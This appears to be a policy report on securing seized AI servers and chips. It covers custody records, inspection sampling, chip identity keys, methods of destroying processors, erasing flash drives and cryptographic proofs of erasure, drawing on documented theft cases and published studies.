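Patrick Yaroch, a supervisor in the FBI's counterintelligence division, stole cryptocurrency without relying on a contractor. He pleaded guilty in November 2026 to wire fraud and money laundering. The Block's *Ex-FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.47 million in crypto from wallets* (2026) reported that he had searched FBI databases for passwords and other credentials, then used them to make about 100 transfers from at least 79 wallets. The wallets were connected to 35 investigations. Most belonged to people the FBI was investigating,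 and the government had not seized them, so the thefts were not strictly a failure to protect seized property. Yaroch also stole from crime victims and from a wallet the FBI had funded for an operation.

Agents who seize a server should store its passwords and encryption keys separately from the case file and give fewer people access to them. If agents find the key to an encrypted drive and type it into the case file, everyone who can read the file and reach the drive can read the model. Yaroch could apparently read the credentials from his desk, and after each theft he checked FBI systems to see whether anyone had noticed.

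In all three cases, the custodian or agency seems to have learned of the thefts from the thief or from someone outside its own routine checks. *FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.4 million in crypto from nation-state* (Greig, 2026) reports that Yaroch confessed to a Justice Department employee in July 2026. Daghita had reportedly been taunting an independent analyst and sent him tiny amounts of cryptocurrency. The analyst traced those payments to government wallets and exposed him. A traffic stop led to the discovery of Yates's theft.

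This is worrying for AI chips, which would probably be harder to trace than guns or cryptocurrency. Police routinely look up the serial number of a gun found at a crime scene, and anyone can follow cryptocurrency on a public ledger. A stolen H100 would go into a server in a private data centre, where police are unlikely to see it. Custodians therefore can't count on outsiders to tell them about a theft and need checks of their own.

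### Why there is no loss rate

Audits and prosecutions can't show what share of seized goods goes missing. HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, reported on an audit of guns held by US Customs and Border Protection. Inspectors visited 12 storage sites and found 126 guns that were not at the address in the agency's records. That is about one in a thousand of the 126,750 guns the agency had that year, but the true error rate could be much higher because the inspectors did not check every site. The auditors also concluded that the agency could account for its guns, so the 126 guns had the wrong location on record but were not lost.

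Inspectors also tend to look where something has already gone wrong. DOJ OIG audited the Martinsburg facility again in 2022 because of Yates, so that audit is a poor guide to the average government store. Undetected thefts have the opposite effect and make custody look more secure than it is. If the Philadelphia police had not stopped that car, the facility's records might still show no losses for those years.

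These cases show more about how custody fails than about how often it fails. Different agencies holding different goods had the same weaknesses: parts without individual identifying numbers, long gaps between counts, and people who could enter alone. A government can correct these weaknesses without knowing how often custody fails. It should give little weight to a custodian's claim that nothing has ever gone missing unless someone has regularly counted the individual items.

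### A custody record for AI chips

ATF's reformed process for destroying guns is a useful starting point. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Firearm Disposal* (2022) describes the process as of January 2022. The destruction facility sends each field office a shipping case and two padlocks, and keeps the only keys. When the case comes back, two staff members open it in a vault and match every gun's make, model and serial number to an approved form. Just before destruction, at least two people count the guns again, including an ATF investigator with no stake in the result. The facility also schedules deliveries so it can destroy guns on the day they arrive.

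The second count addresses the weekend gap that Yates used. Still, auditors found staff propping open secure doors for convenience and letting unauthorized people into the vault. One of 13 cameras had stopped working, and nobody had noticed until the auditors pointed it out. They judged that theft was most likely when staff moved guns from their cases onto carts and when they wheeled the carts into the destruction area. DOJ OIG still listed two of the audit's ten recommendations as open in February 2025.

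For AI chips, the record should begin with an inventory of parts. Agents would write down the serial number of each server, baseboard, chip and drive, and photograph them in place. Heat sinks cover the chips on a baseboard, so someone may have to power up the board to read each chip's number. Agents who don't have time for the inventory at the warehouse can seal the boxes and do it later, as long as they note in the record that nobody has counted the contents yet.

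A count stays reliable for longer if the package has a numbered seal that breaks when someone opens it. The inventory team would photograph the seal and give its number to an office outside the store. At the next check, an intact seal with the right number is good evidence that the contents have not changed. A skilled thief may still be able to open or copy a seal, so someone should occasionally break one and count anyway. Staff also need to put on a new seal after each opening, a step they skipped with the submachine guns.

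Two people should be present whenever anyone opens the storage room. They should come from different organizations if possible, since colleagues on the same shift may be friends or feel obliged to the same boss. A guard can protect the outside of the room without having a key. The IRS manual already describes a suitable arrangement, called administrative custody, in which the contractor provides a secure space and the agency strictly controls who enters. Two rules for ordinary IRS storage would also suit chips. Most visitors need a signed order, and the contractor may not move anything without the agency's approval.

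Someone who is not responsible for storing the chips should also count them. An inspector can look for each chip on the list to find out what is missing. She should also check each item on the shelves against the list to find anything that nobody recorded. The first check alone would never have found the FBI's loose drives, because they were not on the list. Someone outside the store should keep a copy of the list so that a staff member who steals a chip cannot hide the theft by deleting the chip's record.

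These measures cost little compared with the value of what they protect. After the Martinsburg thefts, an internal ATF assessment listed 15 security weaknesses and put the cost of fixing them at about $625,000, roughly 2% of the value of the New Jersey baseboards and servers. Delay is probably the bigger objection, because agents may resent spending days on serial numbers while a smuggler's other shipments are leaving the country. It would be reasonable to seize the hardware first and count it within a few days, but 21 months is too long to wait.

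### Labels and identity keys

Even a careful count of serial numbers can be fooled, because a sticker can be moved from one machine to another. In the Super Micro case, where the buyer on paper was a company in Bangkok, the conspirators allegedly moved the labels from genuine servers to dummy ones, so an inspector with a complete list of serial numbers would have found every one. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* described surveillance video, released by officials, of someone loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer.

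A dishonest employee could do the same in a government storage facility by moving the stickers from seized servers to broken machines of the same size. The New Jersey smugglers instead used labels to disguise genuine chips. An inspector needs to examine the hardware to detect either deception.

She can expose a crude dummy by weighing the server, or by opening the case and counting the chips. A better dummy might contain real chips that are old or broken, so she should also switch it on and run a standard calculation whose speed on an H100 or H200 she knows. These tests are enough for most purposes, because a thief gains little by swapping one working H200 for another.

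Power use also helps in tracking chips outside government storage. According to Engadget, officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company did not have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it needed for the servers it was buying. Nvidia disputed this, arguing that a start-up's growth plans are not a warning sign. Servers in government storage are switched off, so inspectors cannot use electricity bills to check on them.

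Identifying a particular chip requires something harder to transfer to another chip than a sticker. During production, a manufacturer can build into each chip a secret number, called a private key, that the chip can use but nobody can easily read out. The manufacturer also publishes a matching public key, with a signed statement that it belongs to the chip with a given serial number. Some processors already have keys like this so that customers who rent them remotely can check the hardware.

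To test a chip, the inspector sends it a long random number that she has just generated. The chip combines this number with its private key to produce a signature, which she checks with the public key. Only a chip with the right private key can produce a valid signature. A thief can't prepare the signature in advance or replay an old one, because the random number is different each time.

A dummy with a hidden network connection could still pass the test by sending the random number to the stolen chip in another country and returning the genuine signature within a second or so. To prevent this, the inspector should move the board to her own test machine, with no network cable and preferably in a room that blocks radio signals. A skilled enough laboratory might also extract the private key from a stolen chip and put it in a fake, though that would be a lot of work for one chip.

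The test is less useful in some ordinary situations. A chip that is too damaged to start cannot sign anything, so the inspector would have to rely on its markings and the seal. The test also depends on the manufacturer keeping its list of public keys accurate for years. Agents need to run it soon after the seizure, because a swap before the first test would put the wrong chip's key on the record. A correct signature shows only that the chip is in storage at the time of the test, so it would not reveal whether someone had used the chip elsewhere and returned it.

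### How many servers to test

Testing every server takes time, so an inspector may prefer to test a random sample. Suppose a store holds 72 servers, the number Malaysian customs seized in June 2026, and a thief has replaced four with dummies. The inspector randomly selects 18 servers, a quarter of the total, and uses a test that always detects a dummy.

She misses the theft only if all four dummies are among the 54 servers she leaves out. The chance that one particular dummy is among those 54 is 54/72. If it is, the chance that the next one is also there is 53/71, and so on for all four:

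(54 × 53 × 52 × 51) ÷ (72 × 71 × 70 × 69) ≈ 0.307

So she has about a 69% chance of finding at least one dummy. That may be enough to deter a thief who fears prison, but he still has nearly one chance in three of getting away with it. To raise her chance to 95%, she has to test at least 38 servers, more than half of the store.

The answer depends heavily on how many dummies there are:

| Dummies among 72 servers | Chance of finding at least one by testing 18 | Tests needed for at least 95% |
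|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 69 |
| 2 | 44% | 56 |
| 4 | 69% | 38 |
| 8 | 91% | 22 |

Random testing can easily miss a small theft, though it works well against a large one. To be 95% sure of detecting the theft of a single server, the inspector must test almost all of them. For a store this small, she may as well test all 72, especially when each is worth well over $100,000. At half an hour per server, that would take 36 hours.

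Sampling makes more sense for the routine checks between full inventories. If the inspector tests a new random sample of 18 servers on each of three visits, the chance that all three samples miss four dummies that were there from the start is only about 3%. Testing 54 different servers on one day would do slightly better, with a 0.3% chance of a miss. But a theft the following week would go unnoticed until the next inventory, so three separate visits seem preferable.

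These figures assume that the inspector chooses servers at random and that the custodian doesn't learn the choice in advance. An employee who knows which 18 servers will be tested can make sure that those 18 are genuine. The inspector should therefore draw the numbers herself when she arrives and have the servers brought out while she watches. The test matters as much as the sample, because an inspector who only reads labels could check all 72 servers and find none of the four dummies.

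The same arithmetic applies to stolen chips. If a thief removes one chip from each of four servers, an inspector who tests all eight chips in each of 18 servers has the same 69% chance of finding a gap. If she tests only one chip per server, her chance falls to about 12%.

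## Tests of destroying chips and erasing storage

Destroying an AI server means ruining its chips and erasing its drives. Researchers have tested ways of erasing drives for more than 20 years, though mostly on drives unlike those in an AI server. Nobody seems to have published a test of ways to destroy an AI chip, so any method has to be judged by how the chip is built and what repairers can salvage.

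### Which parts of a chip are worth saving

An H100 consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. The processor die, which does the computing, covers about 8 square centimetres and contains 80 billion transistors. Stacks of memory sit beside it, and a thin silicon layer underneath carries the wiring between them. The package sits on a small circuit board with the parts that supply its power, forming a module that plugs into a baseboard.

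Most of a module's value lies in the die and the memory stacks, which only a few factories can make. The boards and power parts are much easier to replace. Removing the power parts stops the chip from working, but a technician with a soldering station and spares can probably revive it. This doesn't count as destruction, though it might suit a government that wants to disable chips during a trial and may have to return them.

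Repairers regularly save chips from dead boards. Workshops in China take the processors off Nvidia's gaming cards, solder them to new boards with twice as much memory, and sell the rebuilt cards for AI work. Chinese workshops also repair broken A100s and H100s, because new ones are hard to get. This trade shows that a card that won't start may still carry a working processor. It doesn't show that anyone can reuse the pieces of a broken H100 package, because a gaming card's memory sits in separate chips on the board, which makes the card easier to take apart.

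Drilling destroys a chip if the drill goes through the die. Silicon is brittle, so the hole would crack the die and probably short-circuit its power supply. An H100 can survive some manufacturing defects because the factory isolates them, and Nvidia sells it with only 132 of the die's 144 computing units switched on. Damage from a drill would not be isolated. A hole a few centimetres to one side would ruin the board but leave the die intact.

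An industrial shredder that cuts to 25 millimetres would break nearly every die, which is a little under 3 centimetres across, but it could leave memory stacks whole because they are only about 1 centimetre across. A machine that cuts to 2 millimetres would turn the die into about 200 pieces. A copper smelter leaves even less, because the chip's wiring melts into the copper and its silicon ends up in the slag.

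| Method | What remains | Could someone reuse the processor? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing power parts | A complete package on a damaged board | Yes, after an ordinary repair |
| Drilling the board beside the package | A complete package | Probably, on another board |
| Drilling through the die | A broken die, perhaps with intact memory stacks | No |
| Shredding to 25 millimetres | Broken dies, perhaps with intact memory stacks | Very unlikely |
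| Shredding to 2 millimetres | Small fragments | No |
| Smelting | Metal and slag | No |

A worker can also destroy a chip by applying too high a voltage. But the chip would look the same afterwards, so a witness couldn't tell it from a working chip that was unplugged.

### Standards for data, not for processors

Neither of the main American guides to destroying computer equipment covers processors. In the July 2025 draft of the NIST guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard write that the concern "revolves around the recorded data rather than the media itself". The National Security Agency has stricter rules for its own staff and contractors. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) lists types of memory and storage, from paper tape to flash drives, but has no entry for processors.

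The gap matters because an AI chip can satisfy the rules for its memory and still work. NSA considers the kinds of memory in the stacks and inside the die sanitized within 60 minutes of removing all power, including backup batteries. An H100 that has been without any power for an hour therefore has nothing left in those memories to destroy, but a buyer could still use it.

NSA also accepts burning solid-state storage at more than 500°C. That is hot enough to melt the solder and burn the plastic in an AI chip, but not to melt its copper or silicon. The die would very probably fail after such a fire, since factories avoid heating finished wiring much above 400°C. But NSA's rule is meant for erasing data, so meeting it is weak evidence that a processor will never run again.

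An agency that wants to destroy chips will have to write its own rule, which could require workers to break every die and every memory stack. NSA invites questions about devices its manual does not cover, so the agency could ask NSA's engineers to test the rule on a few chips before relying on it.

### The current rules for storage

The NIST guide distinguishes clearing a drive, which prevents ordinary data recovery, from purging or destroying it, which should prevent recovery even by a state laboratory. In the final revision, from September 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard removed the detailed instructions for every technique except cryptographic erasure. They instead refer readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications, or another standard approved by their organization.

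Security staff used to overwrite a hard disk many times with different patterns, in some cases 39. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell them to stop, because the extra passes add very little protection. They also warn that bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

The draft advises against shredding drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because each piece of a drive now holds more data and the materials are harder. NSA allows staff to "disintegrate" solid-state drives in approved machines. The two positions are compatible if NSA's machines cut finely enough. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) required particles of nominally 2 millimetres for solid-state devices. The 2026 edition gives that size only for magnetic tape and, for solid-state drives, refers users to a list of approved machines.

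Fragment size matters because flash chips store data densely. If a chip stores 125 gigabytes on 70 square millimetres of silicon, roughly what current chips manage, a fragment 2 millimetres square would hold around 7 gigabytes. Reading it would be extremely difficult because the fragment has lost its connections to the rest of the chip. A coarse shredder is much worse because it might leave the whole chip intact, which someone could then solder to a reader.

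NSA has also changed its rules as drives have changed. Some hard disks made after 2020 use a laser to heat the surface while writing. For these, the only method NSA itself specifies is burning at more than 670°C, although machines on its approved list may use other methods. NSA's rules for solid-state drives do not include demagnetizing, which was once a standard way to ruin a hard disk.

### Second-hand disks

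Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used hard drives from eBay and other sellers for less than $1,000 in total and searched them for data. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, 129 of the drives worked and only 12 had been properly sanitized. On 28 drives the owners had made little or no attempt to erase anything, and one of these held a year of transactions from a cash machine in Illinois.

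Lawrence Journal-World's *Discarded drives create privacy concerns* adds that 69 of the working drives still had recoverable files, and that 49 contained significant personal information. Many owners had tried and failed to erase their data. About 60% of the disks had been formatted, but the Windows format command of the time mostly checked that each block still worked, without overwriting it. On one formatted disk the students found more than 5,000 credit card numbers.

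These were magnetic disks, which a single complete overwrite would have erased. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people carry out erasure than of how well erasure can work. Staff at an evidence store should be better trained than the average eBay seller, but the FBI's open boxes of loose drives suggest that this isn't guaranteed.

More recent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Blancco, which makes erasure software, says that over 30% of businesses in its 2026 report had leaked data in the previous year, and that a third of those leaks came from reused drives or devices. That would be about one business in ten, though the figures come from a survey rather than tests of drives.

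### Why flash drives are harder to erase

A flash drive cannot overwrite a small piece of data in place, because it writes in small units called pages but erases only whole blocks, each made of 64 to 256 pages in the chips of 2011. When a computer saves a new version of a file, the drive writes it to fresh pages and updates an internal map. The old version stays in the chips until the drive erases that block. The computer can no longer read it, but someone who removes the chips can.

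In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested how much data remains on a drive after attempts to erase it. They filled drives with a recognizable pattern, repeated five times in every 512 bytes. Each copy carried a number and a checksum so they could tell which piece had survived. They then tried to erase the drives, took them apart, and read the chips directly with a device that cost $1,000 to build. They thought a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

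Eight of the 12 drives reported support for a standard command that erases everything. One of these encrypted its data, so the team couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, four erased their data reliably. Two had a bug that usually stopped the command after the first block, but they reported the failure. The last reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open the files.

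Overwriting the whole drive twice was enough to erase most of the drives that the team could check, but one still had about 1% of its data, or 1 gigabyte, after 20 passes. The team also tried demagnetizing seven flash chips with a machine that can thoroughly erase a modern hard disk, and every chip kept all its data.

| Method | What Wei and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Worked reliably on 4 of the 7 drives they could check |
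| Overwriting the whole drive | Usually worked after two passes, but one drive kept 1% after 20 |
| Overwriting one file | Between 4% and 75% of the file remained on internal drives |
| Overwriting free space 100 times | 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained on the internal drive tested |
| Demagnetizing | All data remained on all seven chips |

The results for erasing single files are the most worrying for AI models. Wei and colleagues tried 13 published methods, including several government standards, and none worked every time. A technician who deletes only the model from a server's drive may therefore leave much of it in the drive's chips. Anyone who must remove a model should erase the whole drive, even if that means copying other files elsewhere first.

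Part of the problem is storage that the computer can't access. The drives had 6% to 25% more capacity than advertised and used the extra as working space. On one of the 3.84-terabyte data drives in an H100 server, that would be 0.23 to 0.96 terabytes. The upper figure is almost enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, although the server splits each file across eight drives.

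Surviving fragments of a model are less useful to a thief than fragments of a list of credit cards. He can use a single card number, but he can't do much with a scattered 1% of a model's weights, so erasing all but a small part of a model is probably enough. Erasing only a small part achieves very little, because models tolerate small errors fairly well and a copy missing 1% of its weights might still work. Passwords and encryption keys need more thorough erasure, since they may fit in a few dozen bytes and a small surviving fragment of the storage could hold a whole one.

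These drives are now 15 years old. None of the 12 supported the newer command for erasing every block that holds user data, including blocks the computer can't reach, because the command's specification was still a draft. Current drives commonly offer such commands, and they may well work better. But no public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment on the drives in AI servers. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that users must trust the manufacturer to have built the commands properly. An agency could check this by buying a few drives of the same model, filling them with a pattern, erasing them and reading their memory chips.

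### Cryptographic erasure

A self-encrypting drive scrambles everything it stores with a secret key, usually called the media encryption key. It may protect that key with a second one, called a wrapping key, which can depend on the user's password. To erase the drive, a technician sends a command that destroys either key. This usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive is.

Erasing a drive by destroying its encryption key works only if the key is hard to guess and the encryption is sound. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. But if a faulty random number generator can produce only 2³² different keys, or about 4.3 billion, a computer that tests a million keys a second could try them all in 72 minutes. The drive would look normal, and the erase command would still report success.

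Cryptographic erasure also fails if the owner backed up the key or gave it to someone else for safekeeping, because anyone with that copy can still read the data if they get hold of the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard are particularly wary of software-based encryption, because it tends to keep keys in ordinary files. They also warn against cryptographic erasure if someone turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. Agents rarely know the history of a seized drive, so they shouldn't rely on this method alone.

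Destroying a drive's encryption key does not affect files already copied from the drive. When an examiner unlocks a drive and copies its files, the copy is readable unless she encrypts it again.

Some manufacturers have also handled keys badly. In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel studied the software inside drives that three manufacturers had made between 2014 and 2018. In a talk of the same title on this research, Meijer said that many models allowed complete recovery of the data without any password or other secret. Those drives therefore already held everything needed to decrypt the data, and the password controlled access to it without being part of the key.

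Flash drives move data around so that no part of a chip wears out early, and this can leave an unprotected encryption key on the drive. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* quotes the researchers on how this happens. The drive first stores the key unprotected. When the user sets a password, the drive writes a protected version, possibly in a different place, and marks the old location as unused. The unprotected key can remain there until something overwrites it. A drive that erases only the current copy of its key could leave an older copy behind in the same way.

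Meijer and van Gastel broke into locked drives and did not try to recover data from erased ones. Their work is therefore good evidence of careless key handling but weaker evidence that cryptographic erasure fails. The Open University of the Netherlands' *Bernard van Gastel presented paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security* lists the affected brands as Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk.

According to TechSpot, Crucial released corrected software for all its affected drives, while Samsung updated its portable drives and advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. CERT/CC, an American centre that tracks security flaws, listed Western Digital as affected. Seagate told the centre that its self-encrypting drives were not affected. Agents who seize a drive can't assume that its owner installed a fix.

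Cryptographic erasure is also hard to confirm. Wei and colleagues could read every chip in an encrypted drive and still not know whether the key was gone, because the scrambled data looks the same either way. They describe a method called SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key and then erases every block. Someone can then take the drive apart and check that the blocks are empty. SAFE is slower than destroying the key alone, but it still protects the data if either step fails.

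Cryptographic erasure of a seized server is most useful just before its drives are set aside to await destruction. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest something similar for office computers, where an employee erases the drive at the desk before sending it to a disposal site. If the FBI had done this with the drives that waited up to 21 months on its warehouse floor, a thief probably couldn't have read them. The agency must wait until the court no longer needs the data, but then it has little reason to delay.

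### What a witness can check

A witness should first confirm that the item about to be destroyed is the right one. For a chip, she can repeat the inspector's checks: the serial number, a standard calculation and, if the manufacturer provides identity keys, the signature test. She should do these checks minutes before the destruction.

NSA tells staff to remove identifying labels before sanitizing a drive, which helps secrecy but makes the drive harder for a witness to identify. She should record and photograph the numbers on the labels before they come off, then keep the drive in sight until it enters the machine. If the data matters as much as the drive, she can read some of the data and compare it with the copy taken at seizure, in case someone has moved the label to a blank drive.

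A witness can follow the destruction most easily if workers destroy one chip at a time. The New Jersey baseboards carry 728 H200s, and drilling each one in front of a camera would take about 24 hours at two minutes per chip, which is tedious but feasible. Shredding whole baseboards would be much faster, but the witness would first have to confirm that each board held all eight chips. She also needs to see the die, which may mean removing the heat sink.

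A worker can check the size of the pieces by passing the debris through a sieve and sending anything too large back to the machine. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a shredder that runs normally but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organization allows, and they don't count the result as effective. Weighing the debris would reveal a missing server but probably not a missing chip. On a load of 500 kilograms, a scale accurate to 0.1% could be wrong by half a kilogram, which is more than a bare H100 package weighs.

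The NSA wants staff to destroy items in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, so that nobody can pick out the pieces of a particular drive. Mixing also prevents a witness from matching fragments to serial numbers. A reasonable compromise is to break each item separately under observation and then shred everything together.

Afterwards the witness can sign the destruction certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, how the result was checked, and the name, date, place and signature of whoever checked it. They make it optional to note whether backups exist and where, but this should be compulsory for model weights, since the backup may be worth as much as the drive. They also note that certificates can't show whether all of an organization's drives have been sanitized unless the organization has tracked them from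 the start.

A witness can observe less when a drive is erased rather than destroyed. She can watch the technician send the erase command, note the success message and read parts of the drive to see whether the old data has gone. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard no longer consider such sampling necessary unless the organization requires it. But sampling takes little time and would have exposed the drive that reported success and erased nothing. It would not reveal data in the hidden working space or a surviving copy of a key. A proof of erasure is meant to give the witness better evidence than a success message.

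## What a mathematical proof of erasure can and cannot show

A proof of erasure works because a full memory has no room for anything else. An inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for answers that the device can give only if it has stored that data. Correct answers mean the old contents are gone. Unlike cryptographic erasure, which leaves the encrypted data in place, this method overwrites the data. Cryptographers designed these protocols for cheap sensors that might carry malicious software, and nobody seems to have used one on seized equipment.

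### Filling the memory

In 2010, Perito and Tsudik described the simplest version of a proof of erasure in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The inspector sends the device as many random bits as it can store, and the device writes them over its existing contents. The device then sends all the bits back, and the inspector compares them with her own copy.

Suppose someone has rigged a device with room for *n* bits so that it secretly keeps *b* bits of old data. It has only *n* − *b* bits left for the random data, so its memory can end up in at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ different states. The inspector could have sent any of 2ⁿ different strings. Each state leads to one answer, so the device can answer correctly for at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ of those strings, and its chance of passing is at most:

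2ⁿ⁻ᵇ ÷ 2ⁿ = 1 ÷ 2ᵇ

If the device keeps just 100 bits of old data, its chance of guessing the random data it threw away to make room is less than one in 10³⁰. A faster processor would not help, because no calculation can recover that random data.

Returning all the data takes as long as sending it. Perito and Tsudik therefore shorten the reply to a digest, a short string like a hash. An ordinary hash would be unsafe here, because the device could update the hash as each piece arrived, discard the piece and never overwrite anything. Their protocol prevents this by using a digest that also depends on a key, which the inspector sends last:

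1. The inspector generates random data as large as the device's writable memory.
2. She sends the data, and the device stores it as it arrives.
3. The last part of the data, at least 128 bits long, is the key.
4. The device uses the key to compute a digest of everything that came before it, and returns the result.
5. The inspector computes the same digest from her own copy and compares the two.

The device can't start computing the digest until it receives the key, which arrives after all the other data. It must therefore have stored that data somewhere, and because the data is random, the device can't compress it to make room for the old contents.

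This argument is convincing but incomplete. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) point out that the proof is informal and does not specify which properties the keyed digest needs. The slower version, in which the device returns everything, does not depend on a digest.

Perito and Tsudik tried their protocol on a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the fastest of three digests took another 28. To save time, they also considered a digest of only a tenth of the memory, in blocks chosen at random. By their formula, a device that held back 1% of its memory would fail this check about 99.4% of the time. (They print 99.94%, which seems to be a slip.)

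The program that runs the protocol has to survive the erasure, and it needs its own working memory. On the sensor, Perito and Tsudik put the program in memory that software can't change, and the program needed less than 300 bytes of working memory. An AI server needs much more.

### Sending a short seed instead

Later protocols avoid sending so much data. The inspector sends a short random seed, and the device uses it to compute enough values to fill its memory. She then asks for some of the values. The obvious way to cheat is to keep only the seed and recompute each value when she asks for it.

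If each value is just the hash of the one before, a rigged device could store every hundredth value and recompute any of the others in at most 99 steps, which would leave 99% of its memory free for old data. Designers instead make many values depend on several earlier ones, in a pattern that makes missing values slow to recompute.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines the required property. If the device should hold 1,000 values but has kept only 900, at least 100 of the values the inspector might ask for must each take a long series of hashes to compute. Each hash in the series depends on the result of an earlier one, so extra processors don't speed up the computation much.

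The device must also be able to compute the values almost in place, overwriting intermediate results as it goes, because any separate working space would be left unerased. Meeting both requirements and still finishing quickly is difficult. In their survey, Gil-Pons and colleagues describe a 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs that erases the whole memory but takes four times as long when the memory doubles. A faster 2014 protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. On a server with 30 terabytes of storage, that would leave about 29 terabytes in which to hide a model.

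### Accomplices and timed replies

All of these protocols can fail if another computer helps the device. A rigged server could keep the model, forward the random data to a second computer and return that computer's answers. Perito and Tsudik therefore make an isolation assumption, that the device communicates only with the inspector during the test. For wireless sensors, they suggest jamming other radio signals to enforce isolation, but Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands.

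A seized server is much easier to isolate than machines in a working data centre, since staff can disconnect and shield it as they would for the signature test on a chip. A data centre has thousands of connected machines, and its operator may refuse to disconnect them.

Bursuc and colleagues replace isolation with a time limit. After the device has filled its memory, the inspector asks for one randomly chosen value at a time and measures how long each reply takes. A distant accomplice might have the right value, but sending him the question and getting his answer back would take too long. He can rewrite the device's memory between questions, but this doesn't help because he can't predict which value the inspector will ask for next.

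A device that has stored 94% of the values can answer at most about 94% of the questions in time. Its chance of answering all of them falls quickly as the inspector asks more:

0.94¹¹² ≈ 0.001

Bursuc and colleagues give an example in which someone tries to hide 6 kilobytes of malicious software on a device with 100 kilobytes of memory. After 112 questions, the chance of succeeding is about one in a thousand.

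That result covers attackers who compute only hashes that belong to the pattern and who never guess. For other attackers, Bursuc and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, and they leave closing the gap to future work. They also describe a version in which the inspector sends all the random data, as in the 2010 protocol, and then asks timed questions, and they prove its guarantee without restricting attackers in these ways.

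The time limit works only if the accomplice is far enough away. Trujillo-Rasua sets out to prove that, under standard assumptions, no protocol can resist an accomplice who may be arbitrarily close to the inspector. In a data centre, the accomplice could be another machine in the same rack. If the inspector allows 1 millisecond for each reply, a signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 km and back, so the limit would not exclude a machine in the next building either. The inspector would still have to disconnect the cables or test all the machines at once.

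### Tests on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare these protocols on the same equipment. They programmed seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the small computers inside appliances and sensors. For the protocols that fill memory with hashes, they tried up to six hash functions. A laptop about a metre away acted as the inspector and communicated with the devices by Bluetooth.

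The table gives the total time in seconds with the fastest hash function for each protocol and device. The 90% guarantees come from asking 71 timed questions and allow a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

| Protocol | Memory erased | Needs isolation | F5529, 2 kilobytes | FR5994, 2 kilobytes | CC2652, 8 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, data sent | All, but no formal proof | Yes | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
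| Karame and Li, data sent | All, but no formal proof | Yes | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, seed | All | Yes | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias, seed | 1/32 | Yes | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, data sent | 90% | No | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, seed | 90% | No | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter seed version | 90% | No | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

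No protocol was best on every device. Sending the data was fastest on the two slower devices, which had simple Bluetooth modules. On the CC2652, which has a faster processor and a more complicated Bluetooth system, sending the data was slower than computing it from a seed. The protocol by Dziembowski and his co-authors scales poorly, but it did well because the devices had so little memory.

The choice of hash function made an even larger difference. On the FR5994, the full seed protocol from Bursuc and colleagues took 13.3 seconds with one hash function and 223.4 seconds with another. The faster function used special circuits in the chip, but Gil-Pons and colleagues warn that nobody has analysed its security thoroughly.

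These are good tests of whether the protocols can run on real devices. They are weaker evidence of complete erasure, because the programs filled only a reserved area of 2 to 8 kilobytes. The F5529 has 138 kilobytes in total, so the test erased less than 2% of its memory. Erasing more risked overwriting memory that the program was using.

### From kilobytes to terabytes

The eight data drives in an H100 server hold about 30 terabytes, nearly four billion times as much as the largest area in that experiment. Sending enough random data to fill them over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes:

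30 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 24,000 seconds

That is about 6.7 hours, and returning all the data would take just as long. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could deliver the data in 10 minutes, but the drives probably could not write it that fast.

No public test seems to have covered a whole data centre. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the company Amodo Design, describes the closest trials, which used a Raspberry Pi (a small hobbyist computer) and hardware with Nvidia's H200 chips. On the Pi, the team erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached drive.

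The team used the seed method from Bursuc and colleagues, which involves computing many values that the device never stores. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) with one large pattern would have taken 61 hours, because a processor would have to compute about 2,000 values for every one it stored. Splitting the memory into smaller sections, each with its own pattern, made the job much faster.

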